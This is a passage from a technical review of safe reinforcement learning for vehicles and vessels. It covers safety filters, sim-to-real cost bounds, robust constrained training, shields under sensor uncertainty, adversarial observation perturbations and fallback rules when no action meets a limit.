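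The filter corrected only 0.04 per cent of steps when the cart had its normal mass. When Haroon and colleagues reduced the mass by 30 per cent, the filter corrected about 14 per cent of steps, and every episode still finished safely. A low correction rate under normal conditions is therefore no evidence that a policy does not need its filter.

A permanent filter also needs a working backup. The proof for Haroon and colleagues' backup applies to simplified equations near the balance point. It does not hold for their three-dimensional quadrotor, where the backup is unstable even at the shortest waiting time. The filter never intervened in the quadrotor tests, so safety came entirely from the policy. If the filter had intervened, the backup might have made the quadrotor less safe.

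### If the filter stops working

| Approach | Main cost | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the filter, with no penalty | Its model, data and computing time at every step | The policy may propose unsafe actions at any time |
| Penalise corrections | A penalty weight to choose, and extra caution near limits | Often safer, but sometimes still dependent |
| Train on executed actions | An algorithm that can learn from actions the policy did not choose | Fewer collisions in familiar scenes, but not in crowded ones |
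| Distil the filter | A working filter during training, and a good choice of invented states | Safe in many tests, but less so in larger teams |

A designer can combine these approaches by distilling the filter into the policy and keeping the filter. That doesn't save computing time, but it helps the policy cope if the filter fails. Gadipudi and colleagues also propose that each robot monitor its own share of ν, which it can calculate with a short formula instead of relying on a central calculation. They plan to use this value to find situations that need more distillation, and it could also serve as a warning during operation.

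In their unfiltered tests, Hamilton et al. and Gadipudi et al. left the filter off from the start. A filter failure partway through a voyage could be harder to survive, because a vessel that relies on its filter may already be close to its limits. Evaluators should therefore also switch the filter off midway through simulated runs, including while it is correcting the policy.

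## When the real environment differs from the simulator

Whether a policy operates safely without its filter or meets an average cost limit, it learned to do so in a simulator, and what it learned applies to that simulator. If the simulator's wind is too light, a proof that the policy meets its limit there covers only light winds. The cost may be higher in heavier winds, by an amount that depends on how much the real environment differs from the simulator.

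### How much the cost can change

Suppose the same policy runs in a simulator and at sea, with the same costs and starting states. Let c_max be the largest possible cost of a step, and let ε be the largest total-variation distance between the two environments' next-state distributions, over all states and actions. Total-variation distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event. With ε = 0.001, for example, the chance that the vessel's next position is within 50 metres of a bank can differ by at most 0.1 percentage points for the same current state and action.

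To compare the expected costs, imagine a voyage that follows the real sea for its first t steps and the simulator from then on. With t = 0 the voyage is wholly simulated, and as t grows it becomes wholly real. Each increase of t by one replaces a single simulated step with a real one. Let V(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s onwards in the simulator. Adding up the changes gives

J_real − J_sim = Σ_t γ^(t+1) · ( E_real[V(s′)] − E_sim[V(s′)] ),

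where s′ is the state that follows step t, and both averages start from the states and actions that the policy reaches at sea. V always lies between 0 and c_max/(1 − γ), so each bracket is at most ε·c_max/(1 − γ) in size. The weights γ^(t+1) add up to γ/(1 − γ), and therefore

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ γ·c_max·ε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 9.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. A policy with a cost of 20 in the simulator could have a cost as high as 29.9 at sea, which is over a limit of 25. Once ε exceeds about 0.01, the bound exceeds 100 and no longer excludes any possible cost.

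Some environments come close to this worst case. Suppose the simulator leaves out a sandbank. At sea, a vessel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of running aground at each step, after which every step incurs a cost of 1. The total cost is 0 in the simulator and about 9.0 at sea.

The bound is pessimistic when the environments differ mainly in states that the policy seldom visits, because ε is a maximum over all states. It is also pessimistic when the policy can soon correct for a disturbance such as a gust, which then changes the future cost by far less than the maximum. Total-variation distance also does not measure how far apart two outcomes are. If an action leaves the vessel exactly 10 metres from a bank in the simulator and exactly 10.01 metres from it at sea, the two outcome distributions do not overlap, so ε is 1 and the bound is 9,900.

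As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, avoid the last problem with the Wasserstein distance W, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Their bound is

J_real ≤ J_sim + γL/(1 − γ) · E[ W ],

where E averages over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation, and L is the most that the real future cost can change per unit of distance. If an error of a metre changes the future cost by at most 2, and the simulator is typically wrong by a centimetre per step, the extra cost is at most 99 × 2 × 0.01, or about 2. However, nobody can calculate L or W without data from the real system, and L may be very large near a rock, where a metre separates a safe passage from a grounding.

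### Training in many simulators at once

Domain randomisation, which the APL researchers used to vary fleet layouts, can also vary the mass, drag or current in a simulator. In a constrained problem, the natural approach is to limit the cost averaged over all the resulting versions of the simulator, but this average can hide failures in individual versions, just as an average over episodes can hide failures in individual episodes.

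Suppose the cost limit d is 25. Half of the training episodes take place in calm water and have a cost of 5 each, and the other half take place in rough water and have a cost of 45 each. The average is exactly 25, so the policy satisfies the constraint, but a vessel stationed in rough water would exceed the limit by 20 on every voyage. A vessel that meets both conditions would also exceed the limit on average if the designer underestimated the share of rough voyages. If 70 per cent of its voyages are rough, the average cost is 33.

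Averaging is only part of the problem. As and colleagues construct an example in which every simulator is close to reality and domain randomisation still produces an unsafe policy. The policy makes a single choice between a bold and a cautious action. Either one leads at random to a state where every later step earns 1 and costs 1, or to a state where nothing more happens. To put numbers on their example, let γ = 0.99 and let the error in each probability be 0.05:

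| Action | Chance of the costly state, simulated | Chance of the costly state, real | Simulated cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.55 | 0.60 | 54.45 | 59.40 |
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0.55 | 49.50 | 54.45 |

With a limit of 54.45, training selects the bold action because it earns more reward and exactly meets the limit in simulation, but in reality only the cautious action meets the limit. All the simulators err in the same direction, so adding more of them does not help. Because reward rises with cost, training also uses up the whole limit and leaves no margin for error.

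Training on a wider range of simulators may not help either. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with a throttle parameter between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in stages to between 0.1 and 0.9. The policies still exceeded their cost limit in the test environment, which included tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics. The training simulator left these out, much as the boat's shield left out the current, and varying the throttle parameter does not add them.

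### Limiting the cost in the worst environment

A robust constrained Markov decision process replaces the average over environments with a maximum. The designer specifies a set P of environments that the policy might encounter, and the problem becomes

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d in every environment in P.

Some versions also use the worst-case reward to evaluate a policy. If the real environment belongs to P, a policy that solves the problem stays within its constraint limit there, regardless of how often each kind of weather occurs.

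This protection usually reduces reward. Suppose a vessel's reward is its speed, up to 20 knots, and the cost of a voyage is half its speed in calm water and 4.5 times its speed in rough water.

| Requirement | Speed in calm water | Speed in rough water | Cost in calm water | Cost in rough water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of 25, one speed | 10 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| At most 25 in each, one speed | 5.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 25 |
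| At most 25 in each, speed adapted to the sea | 20 | 5.6 | 10 | 25 |

If the vessel must use one speed for all conditions, the robust limit cuts that speed by 44 per cent, even in calm water, where the vessel uses little of its cost budget. A policy that can tell calm water from rough recovers most of the lost speed. If no instrument measures the sea state, the policy has to infer it from how the vessel has been responding, which requires memory. Many methods, including that of As and colleagues, use policies without memory because such policies are simpler.

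The usefulness of the guarantee depends on the choice of P. A designer can define P using measured ranges of physical quantities, or include all environments within some distance of one simulator, or all models that agree with the data so far. A small set may leave out the real environment, but a large one may include an environment in which no policy can meet the limit, which makes the whole problem infeasible. P can also contain unrealistic combinations. For example, if wind, current and engine response may each take their worst value at every step, the policy has to prepare for a sequence of conditions that no ship would experience.

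Requiring robustness also weakens the case for Lagrange multipliers. Paternain and colleagues prove that there is no duality gap by combining two policies into a third, whose visits to each state are the average of theirs. Those visits depend on the environment, so a single memoryless policy that matches the average in calm water will generally not match it in rough water, and the proof no longer applies. Choosing between the two policies by coin toss before each episode does give the average in every environment, so the gap closes if the designer accepts such mixtures.

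Training also becomes harder. With an ordinary multiplier, the program maximises r − λc in a single simulator. In a robust problem, as As and colleagues note, the worst environment for reward can differ from the worst one for cost, so no single simulator provides both figures. They describe two algorithms from 2024 that make progress on this. One treats the problem as a game and provably converges to a safe policy. The other also guarantees a near-optimal reward. It uses an epigraph form, which sets a target for reward, looks for a policy that meets both the target and the cost limit, and searches for the highest target that works. Adopting either algorithm means rebuilding much of an existing training program.

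### Raising the cost where simulators disagree

SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, keeps domain randomisation but makes the cost more pessimistic. At each training step, it gives the current state and action to several simulators with different parameters and calculates the variance v of their predicted next states. The policy then trains on

c(s, a) + w·v(s, a),

where the designer chooses the weight w. If half of the simulators predict that a vessel will be 9 metres from a bank and half predict 11, the variance is 1 and the step costs an extra w. The policy learns to avoid situations in which its simulators disagree. Any constrained training method can use the new cost, and with up to 32 simulators per step training took only slightly longer.

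As and colleagues prove that the policy meets its limit in the real environment if the penalty is always at least as large as the mismatch term in their bound. Disagreement between simulators is only a substitute for that term. They also show that, with high probability, the true mismatch is at most the sum of a multiple of v, terms that shrink as the number of simulators grows, and a term proportional to the assumed distance between the real system and the average simulator. Adding simulators does not shrink the last term. If every simulator leaves out the same current, they can all predict the same wrong position.

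Some of the clearest evidence that cost limits fail to carry over comes from experiments on six simulated tasks with altered dynamics. Policies trained in a single simulator exceeded their limits in all six tasks, as did policies trained with domain randomisation, while SPiDR met the limit in all six. RAMU, a rival robust method, also exceeded the limit in the race-car task with missing tyre forces. SPiDR may have succeeded there because its simulators' predictions differ most in fast manoeuvres, where tyre forces matter. These results show whether each task's average cost exceeded the limit, but not what share of individual episodes exceeded it.

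As and colleagues also ran five trials on a real remote-controlled race car and ten on a real Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The robot incurred a cost whenever a joint entered the outermost quarter of its range. On both machines, domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR stayed within it. SPiDR's caution reduced its reward only slightly, and on the car it did better than domain randomisation, whose faster policies often overshot the target. The robot completed every trial with SPiDR, but with RAMU it followed its commands in only about 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest. RAMU had trained in a single simulator without randomisation, which probably explains much of that difference.

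An alternative is to train against a lower limit and hope that the margin covers the mismatch. For the real car, As and colleagues tried training in simulation with limits of 7.5 and 0. Both reduced the cost measured on the car, but neither brought it within the true limit. With the limit at 0, the training method could not find a policy that met it even in simulation. A lower limit adds the same caution everywhere, whereas the penalty in SPiDR adds the most where the simulators are least reliable.

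However, the hardware results depended on the choice of w. On the car, As and colleagues tested w = 0 and values from 45 to 65. They recommend starting with a large value, testing the policy on the real system, and lowering w until the real cost is close to the limit. A navy that followed this procedure would tune its safety margin in trials at sea. The first test is safe only if the initial w is large enough, which the designer has to judge from experience.

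### Starting from a policy that is already safe

The remaining methods let a policy keep learning in the real environment. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts with a cautious policy, called a policy prior, that already meets the cost limit d. Its method, SOOPER, lets a second policy learn to do better than the prior. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the new policy takes this action and the prior takes all later ones. If the sum is below d, the new policy may act; otherwise, the prior takes control. For example, if d is 25 and the cost so far is 10, the new policy may act when the estimate is 12 (a total of 22) but not when it is 16 (a total of 26).

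The pessimistic estimate comes from a model learned from real data, with an extra cost at each step for the model's uncertainty. As data accumulate, the uncertainty falls and the prior policy takes over less often. The new policy trains in the model, where an episode ends as soon as the prior policy would take over. The new policy then receives the reward that the prior policy would be expected to earn from that point. Training therefore favours avoiding a takeover when the new policy can safely earn more. An additional reward for visiting states where the model is uncertain encourages the collection of useful data.

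Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of learning. They also prove that the average loss of reward per episode, compared with the best safe policy, eventually falls to zero. The proofs assume that:

- the prior meets the limit under every model that is plausible at the start;
- the error ranges of the learned model contain the true dynamics;
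- random disturbances follow a normal distribution;
- the dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, at rates with known bounds.

The first assumption moves the transfer problem to an earlier stage, because someone must first produce a policy that is safe in an environment it has not yet encountered. Wendl and colleagues list SPiDR as one way to do this. The proof also requires a very large weight on uncertainty. With four state variables, a noise level of 0.1 and the other constants set to 1, the formula gives a weight of 2,970 when γ = 0.99. If the limit were 25 and the uncertainty were the same at every step, the new policy could not act until that uncertainty fell below about 0.00008. A smaller weight lets learning begin sooner, but the theorem then no longer applies.

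In five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the prior was trained on, SOOPER was the only one of four methods to meet the limit throughout learning on every task. Wendl and colleagues then let it learn on a real race car, which received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five repetitions, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout, and the final reward was about twice that of the prior. This is stronger evidence than a test of a finished policy, because the limit was met while the policy was still changing. But the limit applied to expected cost, and Wendl and colleagues leave constraints on particular states to future work.

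Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, instead prepare for a family of environments through meta-learning, which uses experience of many related tasks to learn a new one quickly. In simulation, their method collects a set of policies such that any likely environment has a near-optimal policy close to one in the set. It also finds a single policy that meets the limit, with some margin, in all of these environments. In the real environment, it starts with this safe policy and gradually mixes in the others as it learns which suit the conditions.

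With high probability, every policy or mixture of policies that the program uses in the real environment meets the limit. However, a mixture can meet the limit even if one of its policies does not, as in the coin toss between a bold and a cautious policy. The number of real interactions the program needs depends on how varied the family is, not on the number of states and actions. Ni and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can do substantially better. In their experiment, a small grid world, their method learned faster than the other methods tested and remained safe.

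Its central assumption is that one policy is safe in every environment in the family. Ni and Kamgarpour give the example of a driving policy that avoids collisions in every traffic situation it might meet. The assumption becomes less plausible as the family grows, for the same reason that a large set P can make a robust problem infeasible. The margin also has to cover the difference between the real environment and the nearest simulated one. A margin of 5 on a scale of 100 covers a total-variation distance of only about 0.0005 when γ = 0.99, by the bound derived earlier. The true difference in cost may be much smaller than the bound, but the proof cannot rely on that.

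### A filter that learns from real data

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) aim to satisfy a state-wise constraint and need neither a simulator nor a safe policy to start from. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, trains seven neural networks on real data to predict the next state, and treats this model as reliable only where the networks largely agree. It then trains a safety filter inside the model. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step that is safe and within the reliable region, and a penalty of 100 if the system leaves the safe or reliable region. A control policy learns with this filter in place and collects 40,000 real interactions, after which the program retrains everything. As the reliable region grows, the filter can permit more actions.

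Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated systems that stood in for the real environment, with ten repetitions on each. One was a cart that had to carry an upright pole almost to the end of its track, and the other was a two-legged walker with limits on its height and tilt. On the cart, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per repetition and earned more reward than the other safe methods. On both systems, it reduced failures by a factor of at least 100 compared with a similar method with no safety mechanism, an earlier learned filter and PPO-Lagrangian. The method with no safety mechanism earned the most reward. On the walker, Dyna-SAuR earned about as much as PPO-Lagrangian, but its reliable region grew slowly.

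The filter is not guaranteed to work, because training may not find a good one and the model may be wrong even where its networks agree. Eisele and colleagues checked for such errors in five successive models of the cart. Over a grid of positions, angles and speeds, every prediction in the reliable region had an error below 0.01, so agreement was a good sign of accuracy there. They did not report the same check for the walker, which has 17 state variables, while the cart has four.

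The failure counts also leave out the first stage. Before the filter existed, Eisele and colleagues collected 30,000 interactions with the cart and 4 million with the walker, without any safety constraint. The walker's initial data equal the data from 100 later rounds of learning. The rival methods had the same number of interactions before counting began, so the comparison is fair, but Dyna-SAuR offers no protection during its first real interactions.

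Eisele and colleagues suggest that records of earlier operation could replace that stage; for a ship, these might be logs of voyages under human command. However, the filter needs data on the effects of many different actions in each state, so they replaced every second action in their initial data with a random one. An ordinary ship's log contains no random rudder orders, and a model trained on it might be reliable for so few actions that the filter would permit little beyond what the crew already did.

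## Wrong sensor readings, adversaries and situations with no safe action

Most of the methods described so far, including those that allow for an inaccurate simulator, assume that the controller knows the vehicle's current state. In practice the controller has only an estimate, so a filter can apply its rule correctly to the wrong position. An opponent may also look for the cases the policy handles worst, and sometimes no available action meets the limit. These problems can occur even when the constraint logic is correct.

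### Four metres beyond the boundary

Suppose a barrier filter lets a vehicle approach a boundary at no more than αh, where h is the remaining distance, but the range sensor reads 4 metres too much. A vehicle that always travels at the highest permitted speed then follows

dh/dt = −α(h + 4),

so h + 4 shrinks towards zero and the vehicle settles 4 metres beyond the boundary. With α = 0.5 per second and a start 10 metres away, it crosses after about 2.5 seconds. At that moment the sensor reads 4 metres and the filter still permits 2 metres a second.

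*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this failure on a Segway that had to stay behind a line. In simulation, with a constant error of 0.4 metres, the Segway crossed the line after 3 seconds. The real machine, which estimated its position with a camera, crossed after 6.7 seconds, although its estimated position stayed safe.

The remedy they tested, which builds on *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020), is a margin for estimation error. If the error is never more than ε, the true distance is at least the measured distance minus ε, so a vehicle that controls its velocity directly can use the smaller figure. For other vehicles, the filter evaluates a stricter condition at the estimated state:

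dh/dt − (a + b‖u‖) ≥ −αh,

where u is the action, and a and b grow in proportion to ε. The term b‖u‖ is there because a wrong state also makes the filter misjudge what an action will do, and the mistake is larger for a stronger action. With ε = 0.4 metres, the Segway stayed behind the line in both tests. The proof requires that the error never exceed ε and that a and b be large enough. Cosner and colleagues took ε from measured errors and estimated some of the constants behind a and b by sampling simulated states, so the real machine may not satisfy the proof everywhere.

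A margin reduces the space a vehicle can use. With ε = 4 metres, a vehicle with an exact sensor stops 4 metres short of the boundary, and one whose sensor under-reads the distance by 4 metres stops 8 metres short. In a channel 10 metres wide, the margins from the two banks leave a 2-metre strip in which the filter accepts the estimated position. If ε is above 5 metres, the filter accepts no position.

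Some guarantees also weaken as the estimation error grows. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that its type of margin keeps the system in the original safe set if the error is small. If the error is larger, the guarantee covers only an enlarged set that includes some unsafe states. Very large margin constants don't solve this, because they make the controller react sharply to slight changes in the estimate, which reduces the error it can tolerate. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends guarantees under estimation error to vehicles with limited thrust or braking by keeping the estimated state inside a smaller set.

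### Choosing a side with an uncertain position

A filter can instead look for one action that is safe in every state the vehicle might be in. This is difficult near an obstacle. If the vehicle may be slightly left or right of the obstacle's centre, the better direction to steer depends on which side it is on, so the filter delays choosing one.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares several designs in simulations where a quadrotor flew past an obstacle 1,000 times at each error level. A US Navy research centre supported the work.

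| Filter | Unsafe flights, error level 0.1 | Unsafe flights, error level 0.3 | Flights out of time, error level 0.3 | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Margin that adapts to the error | 0% | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| One action safe in every possible state | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case for drift only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
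| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The last two designs are their own. The "drift only" filter uses the worst case for how the vehicle would move without a command, but uses the estimate to decide which way to steer, so it commits to a side. A further calculation can then confirm that the chosen action was safe in every possible state, though it may fail to confirm some safe actions. The learned margin, which has no proof, comes from a neural network that first imitates this filter and then learns where it can be less cautious.

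Rober and colleagues also tested the learned margin on a four-legged robot that underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18 per cent, and they added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot hit an obstacle in three of ten runs with a standard filter and in none of ten with the learned margin. Ten runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 26 per cent.

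### When the error is a label

A safety margin can allow for errors in measured distance, but not for a classifier's mistakes, which have no size. Suppose a shield protects every contact labelled civilian, and the classifier mislabels 1 civilian contact in 200. Of 400 civilian contacts, 2 on average go unprotected, even though the shield follows its rule every time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes unprotected is about 87 per cent.

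*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) replaces the single estimate with a set of candidates that includes the truth with a chosen probability, and permits an action only if it is allowed for every candidate. In this example, a probability of 99.9 per cent would reduce the expected number of unprotected civilian contacts from 2 to 0.4, but the shield would have to treat every ambiguous contact as civilian.

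The probability comes from calibration data, so it holds on average for contacts that resemble those data. Fog or an unfamiliar type of boat could make errors more common and cause several at once. The probability also applies to each observation separately, so the chance that every set in a long sequence contains the truth is much lower.

### Shields over sets of possible states

Successive observations can also narrow down where a vehicle is. Carr, Junges and colleagues built shields that track every state consistent with the observations and actions so far (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, 2022).

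The boat in the earlier example moves towards an exclusion zone at 2 cells a step and can change its speed by 1. When it is exactly 4 cells away, the shield lets it hold its speed or brake. If its sensor may be wrong by 1 cell, a reading of 4 means that the boat is 3, 4 or 5 cells away. Holding speed would be unsafe from 3, so the shield permits only braking. The boat then moves 1 cell and must be 2, 3 or 4 cells away. A second reading of 4 would on its own mean 3, 4 or 5, but the boat can no longer be 5 cells away, so only 3 and 4 remain possible.

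The program has to solve its game over sets of states, because an action that is safe in each state separately can lead to a set of states that have no safe action in common. Ten states form 1,023 non-empty sets, and each extra state roughly doubles that number. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) keeps the calculation manageable by limiting how many states a set can contain.

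As with the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, the model does not need transition probabilities, but the guarantee does not hold if the model omits a possible transition.

Across six small grid tasks, an agent without a shield broke the safety rule an average of 3,153 times in 5,000 training episodes and 1,023 times after training, while the shielded agent never broke it. An unshielded agent that was given the set of possible states was still unsafe, because it had to learn by experience which actions were dangerous. In one task, the agent could scan its surroundings instead of moving, which reduced the number of possible states and could make more actions available. If a vessel's position is uncertain, it could likewise slow down and take another reading before turning.

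### One depth reading at each step

In *Depth-constrained ASV navigation with deep RL and limited sensing*, Zhalehmehrabi, Meli and colleagues (2025) studied a small uncrewed boat that had to reach a target without running ashore or entering water that was too deep. The boat had no chart, and its only depth sensor measured the water directly beneath it, so it had to infer where the danger was from the depths it had already measured.

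Their program builds a map with a Gaussian process, in which each reading changes the estimated depth nearby and has less effect further away. The program also extends the most recent slope a short distance ahead. The policy receives the estimated slope in four directions, with a measure of confidence for each. The next table gives results from 1,000 simulated episodes on maps not used in training.

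| Policy | Reached the target | Broke the depth limit |
|---|---|---|
| True slopes supplied | 85.8% | 5.7% |
| Estimated map | 76.3% | 12.2% |
| No map | 54.5% | 11.0% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 24.0% | 58.0% |

Even with the true slopes, the policy broke the limit in more than 5 per cent of episodes, so better sensing alone would not have made it safe. The map made the policy much more likely to reach the target, but the policy without a map broke the limit slightly less often, presumably because it ran out of time more often.

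Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues suggest that the Lagrangian policy did badly because the constraint hindered exploration. The constraint may also have been impossible to satisfy on some routes, because the policy was meant to incur no cost but incurred it in the shallowest and deepest thirds of the permitted range.

The policy with the map then steered a real boat without further training and reached the target in four of five runs. In the fifth, it broke the depth limit because the sensor's sampling rate fluctuated. A late reading is also a wrong estimate, because it gives the depth at a place the boat has already left. Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues add that their map assumes a fairly smooth bottom and may miss a submerged rock.

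### Observations that someone has altered

Random sensor errors sometimes cancel out or occur where they do no harm, but an adversary can choose errors that cause harm. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) examines how well trained policies keep to a cost limit when an adversary can alter their observations within a small range. The policies, trained on simulated robots using PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier, had low costs with accurate observations and much higher costs with altered ones.

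The best feasible policy often uses its whole cost budget, and any behaviour that earns more reward must exceed the cost limit, because otherwise it would itself be the best feasible policy. High reward can therefore be a sign that a policy is violating its constraint. For a car rewarded for speed, average cost rose from 0.2 to 184 under altered observations while reward rose from 561 to 625, so an operator who monitored only reward would have seen an improvement.

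The defence is adversarial training, in which the policy learns to meet its limit while the training program alters its observations in harmful ways. The permitted alterations start small and grow, so that the policy doesn't become too cautious early on. The table compares ordinary training with one version of this defence. The rewards are those earned with accurate observations, and each cost is the highest of the averages under the three strongest kinds of alteration tested.

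| Task | Reward, ordinary | Reward, defended | Cost when altered, ordinary | Cost when altered, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, straight run | 561 | 498 | 184 | 0.04 |
| Drone, straight run | 346 | 226 | 79 | 6.6 |
| Four-legged robot, straight run | 703 | 596 | 121 | 1.6 |
| Car, circle | 447 | 275 | 89 | 2.2 |
| Drone, circle | 707 | 358 | 29 | 6.8 |
| Four-legged robot, circle | 187 | 123 | 81 | 5.7 |

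The defence lowered reward by between 11 and 49 per cent. Training with random noise was not an adequate substitute, as it left the cost at 184 on the car's straight run. Domain randomisation may therefore prepare a policy for ordinary sensor noise without protecting it against an opponent.

Liu and colleagues also bound the damage. If L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with its observations, and an alteration has size at most ε, then altering one observation raises the expected cost by at most

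2Lε·c_max·( p + γ/(1 − γ) ),

where c_max is the largest cost of a step and p is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state at the next step. With Lε = 0.01, c_max = 1, p = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the increase is at most about 2. If the adversary can alter every observation, the corresponding bound is 983 above the limit, on a scale where the cost cannot exceed 100. The formula supports smooth policies and a good distance from danger, but gives no useful assurance for a whole voyage.

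A policy that stayed within its safety limit under the worst possible alterations would also do so under all others of the same size, but training only approximates the worst case. The defence does not cover larger alterations. Liu and colleagues warn that the training takes a lot of computation and may be unstable in complex tasks.

### Opponents who adapt

An opponent can push a policy's average cost over the limit without interfering with any sensor. Suppose the limit is 25, and a policy incurs a cost of 0 in one kind of encounter and 60 in another. If 90 per cent of training encounters are of the first kind, the average cost is 6, well within the limit. An opponent who learns that this policy is in use can make every encounter the second kind, which raises the average to 60.

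The proof of an average constraint covers

Σ_z p(z)·C(π, z) ≤ d,

where p(z) is the probability of scenario z and C(π, z) is the policy's expected cost in it. An adaptive opponent changes p in response to π. More test episodes drawn from the old p would only measure the figure of 6 more precisely. A tail constraint has the same weakness, because scenarios that made up the worst 10 per cent of episodes can become all of them. Ordinary model mismatch is different, since rough water doesn't become more frequent because a policy handles it badly.

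Switching to Q would not help for long, because the opponent could switch too. If the controller secretly tosses a fair coin before each encounter to choose between P and Q, the expected cost is 30 whatever the opponent does. No other mixture has a lower worst-case expected cost, and this one is still above the limit. With only these two policies, the problem therefore looked feasible under the training distribution but is infeasible against an opponent who adapts. Designers can train against simulated opponents that also learn, but the result covers only the behaviour those opponents can produce.

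A classifier's error rate is an average over some set of contacts, so it also becomes less reliable when an adversary adapts. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) tests shields for a taxiing aircraft under random and adversarial perception errors. In its comparison with the conformal shield, the adversary affects the conformal sets only indirectly, so the test may not show how badly those sets could fail.

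### Cross-checks and formal checks

A second source of information can expose a false reading. Ding, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *A deep reinforcement learning framework for robust maritime collision avoidance*, trained a policy to follow the collision regulations and tested it with false GPS positions. Their system compares each GPS position with an inertial estimate calculated from the vessel's own motion, and the reward penalises discrepancies between the two. They report that vessels kept to safe paths and avoided collisions during the simulated interference.

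An inertial estimate drifts, so a discrepancy is weaker evidence of a wrong reading the longer a vessel goes without a trusted position. The reward penalty also only discourages the behaviour it penalises and cannot rule it out. A designer could use the same comparison more strictly by having the filter widen its margin whenever the two positions disagree.

Formal verification calculates what the network itself can do over a whole range of inputs, rather than testing inputs one at a time. For example, if a unit in the network computes 2x − y, and x and y each lie between 0 and 1, its output must lie between −1 and 2. Repeating such calculations through the network can prove that the network never commands forward thrust when an obstacle is close ahead. The bounds become looser with each layer, so the method may fail to prove something that is true.

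*Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks*, by Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, combines this kind of analysis with a barrier filter for a simulated aquatic drone. Before deployment, a probabilistic version of verification identifies regions where the policy behaves unsafely. The filter then keeps the drone out of those regions and away from any obstacles it detects. With an ordinary PPO policy, the collision rate fell from 11.2 per cent to zero and the success rate rose from 84.2 to 87.0 per cent. With PPO-Lagrangian, which hardly ever collided anyway, the success rate rose from 84 to 94 per cent. Verification can cover inputs that no tester thought to try, which is valuable against an opponent. But the filter still relies on the drone's sensors, so a false position reading could let the drone enter a forbidden region without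 the filter detecting it.

### When nothing meets the limit

If a current carries a boat towards rocks at 2.5 metres a second and the boat can make only 2 metres a second through the water, it will still drift towards them at 0.5 metres a second or more, whatever it does. A fleet can also have no safe action if countering a raid requires more resources than it has left.

During training, a Lagrange multiplier λ keeps rising while the cost exceeds its limit. If the limit is 25, the lowest achievable cost is 40 and the learning rate is 0.05, λ rises by at least 0.75 at every update and reaches 750 or more after 1,000 updates. The policy is then trained almost entirely to reduce the cost rather than to earn reward. With several costs, the multipliers also set priorities that nobody chose. Recording one cost in seconds instead of minutes makes its excess 60 times larger, so its multiplier grows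 60 times as fast and is applied to a number 60 times as large. That cost then has 3,600 times the weight for the same excess. After training, λ is fixed, and a policy facing a raid in which no action can meet the limits still outputs an action and gives no warning.

Carr and colleagues warn that a shield that only forbids unsafe states can block every action. They therefore also require that the agent's goal remain reachable, which keeps the agent out of dead ends that the model can predict. A current missing from the model can still carry a boat into a dead end, where the shield permits no action.

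A safety filter has no solution to its optimisation problem, so designers often let it relax the constraint, as Vaaler and colleagues did for their model ship. Cosner and colleagues suggest a slack variable s, the amount by which the filter may break its condition. In the earlier example of a boat that controls its own velocity, the filter would solve

minimise ‖u − u_p‖² + M·s² subject to n·u ≥ −αh − s and s ≥ 0,

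where M is a large weight. If the policy proposes 8 metres a second towards the boundary, the limit is 5 and M = 100, the filter permits 5.03. It breaks the condition slightly even though a fully safe action exists.

Slack can also hide danger until it is too late. With α = 0.5, the boat in the current can satisfy the condition until it is 1 metre from the rocks, where the permitted speed falls to 0.5 metres a second. The boat could never have escaped, but a filter that ignored its maximum speed would report no problem until then.

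### A separate rule for the fallback

When two limits conflict, slack produces a compromise that may be worse than meeting either limit alone. Suppose a boat must move to port at 1 metre a second to clear a vessel, and to starboard at 1 metre a second to clear a rock. If the filter weights the two breaches equally and the policy favours neither direction, the filter steers straight ahead and breaks both limits.

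A fallback rule can instead rank the limits by importance. The program first minimises the breach of the most important limit, then reduces the breach of the next as far as it can without increasing the first. If avoiding the other vessel ranks first, the boat turns to port despite the risk from the rock. The ranking is a judgement about whose safety matters most and what the mission is worth, so it can't be learned from data on costs. The authority responsible for the vessel has to set it beforehand, because the controller acts several times a second and there is no time to consult anyone. A commander can still change the ranking if the situation develops slowly enough.

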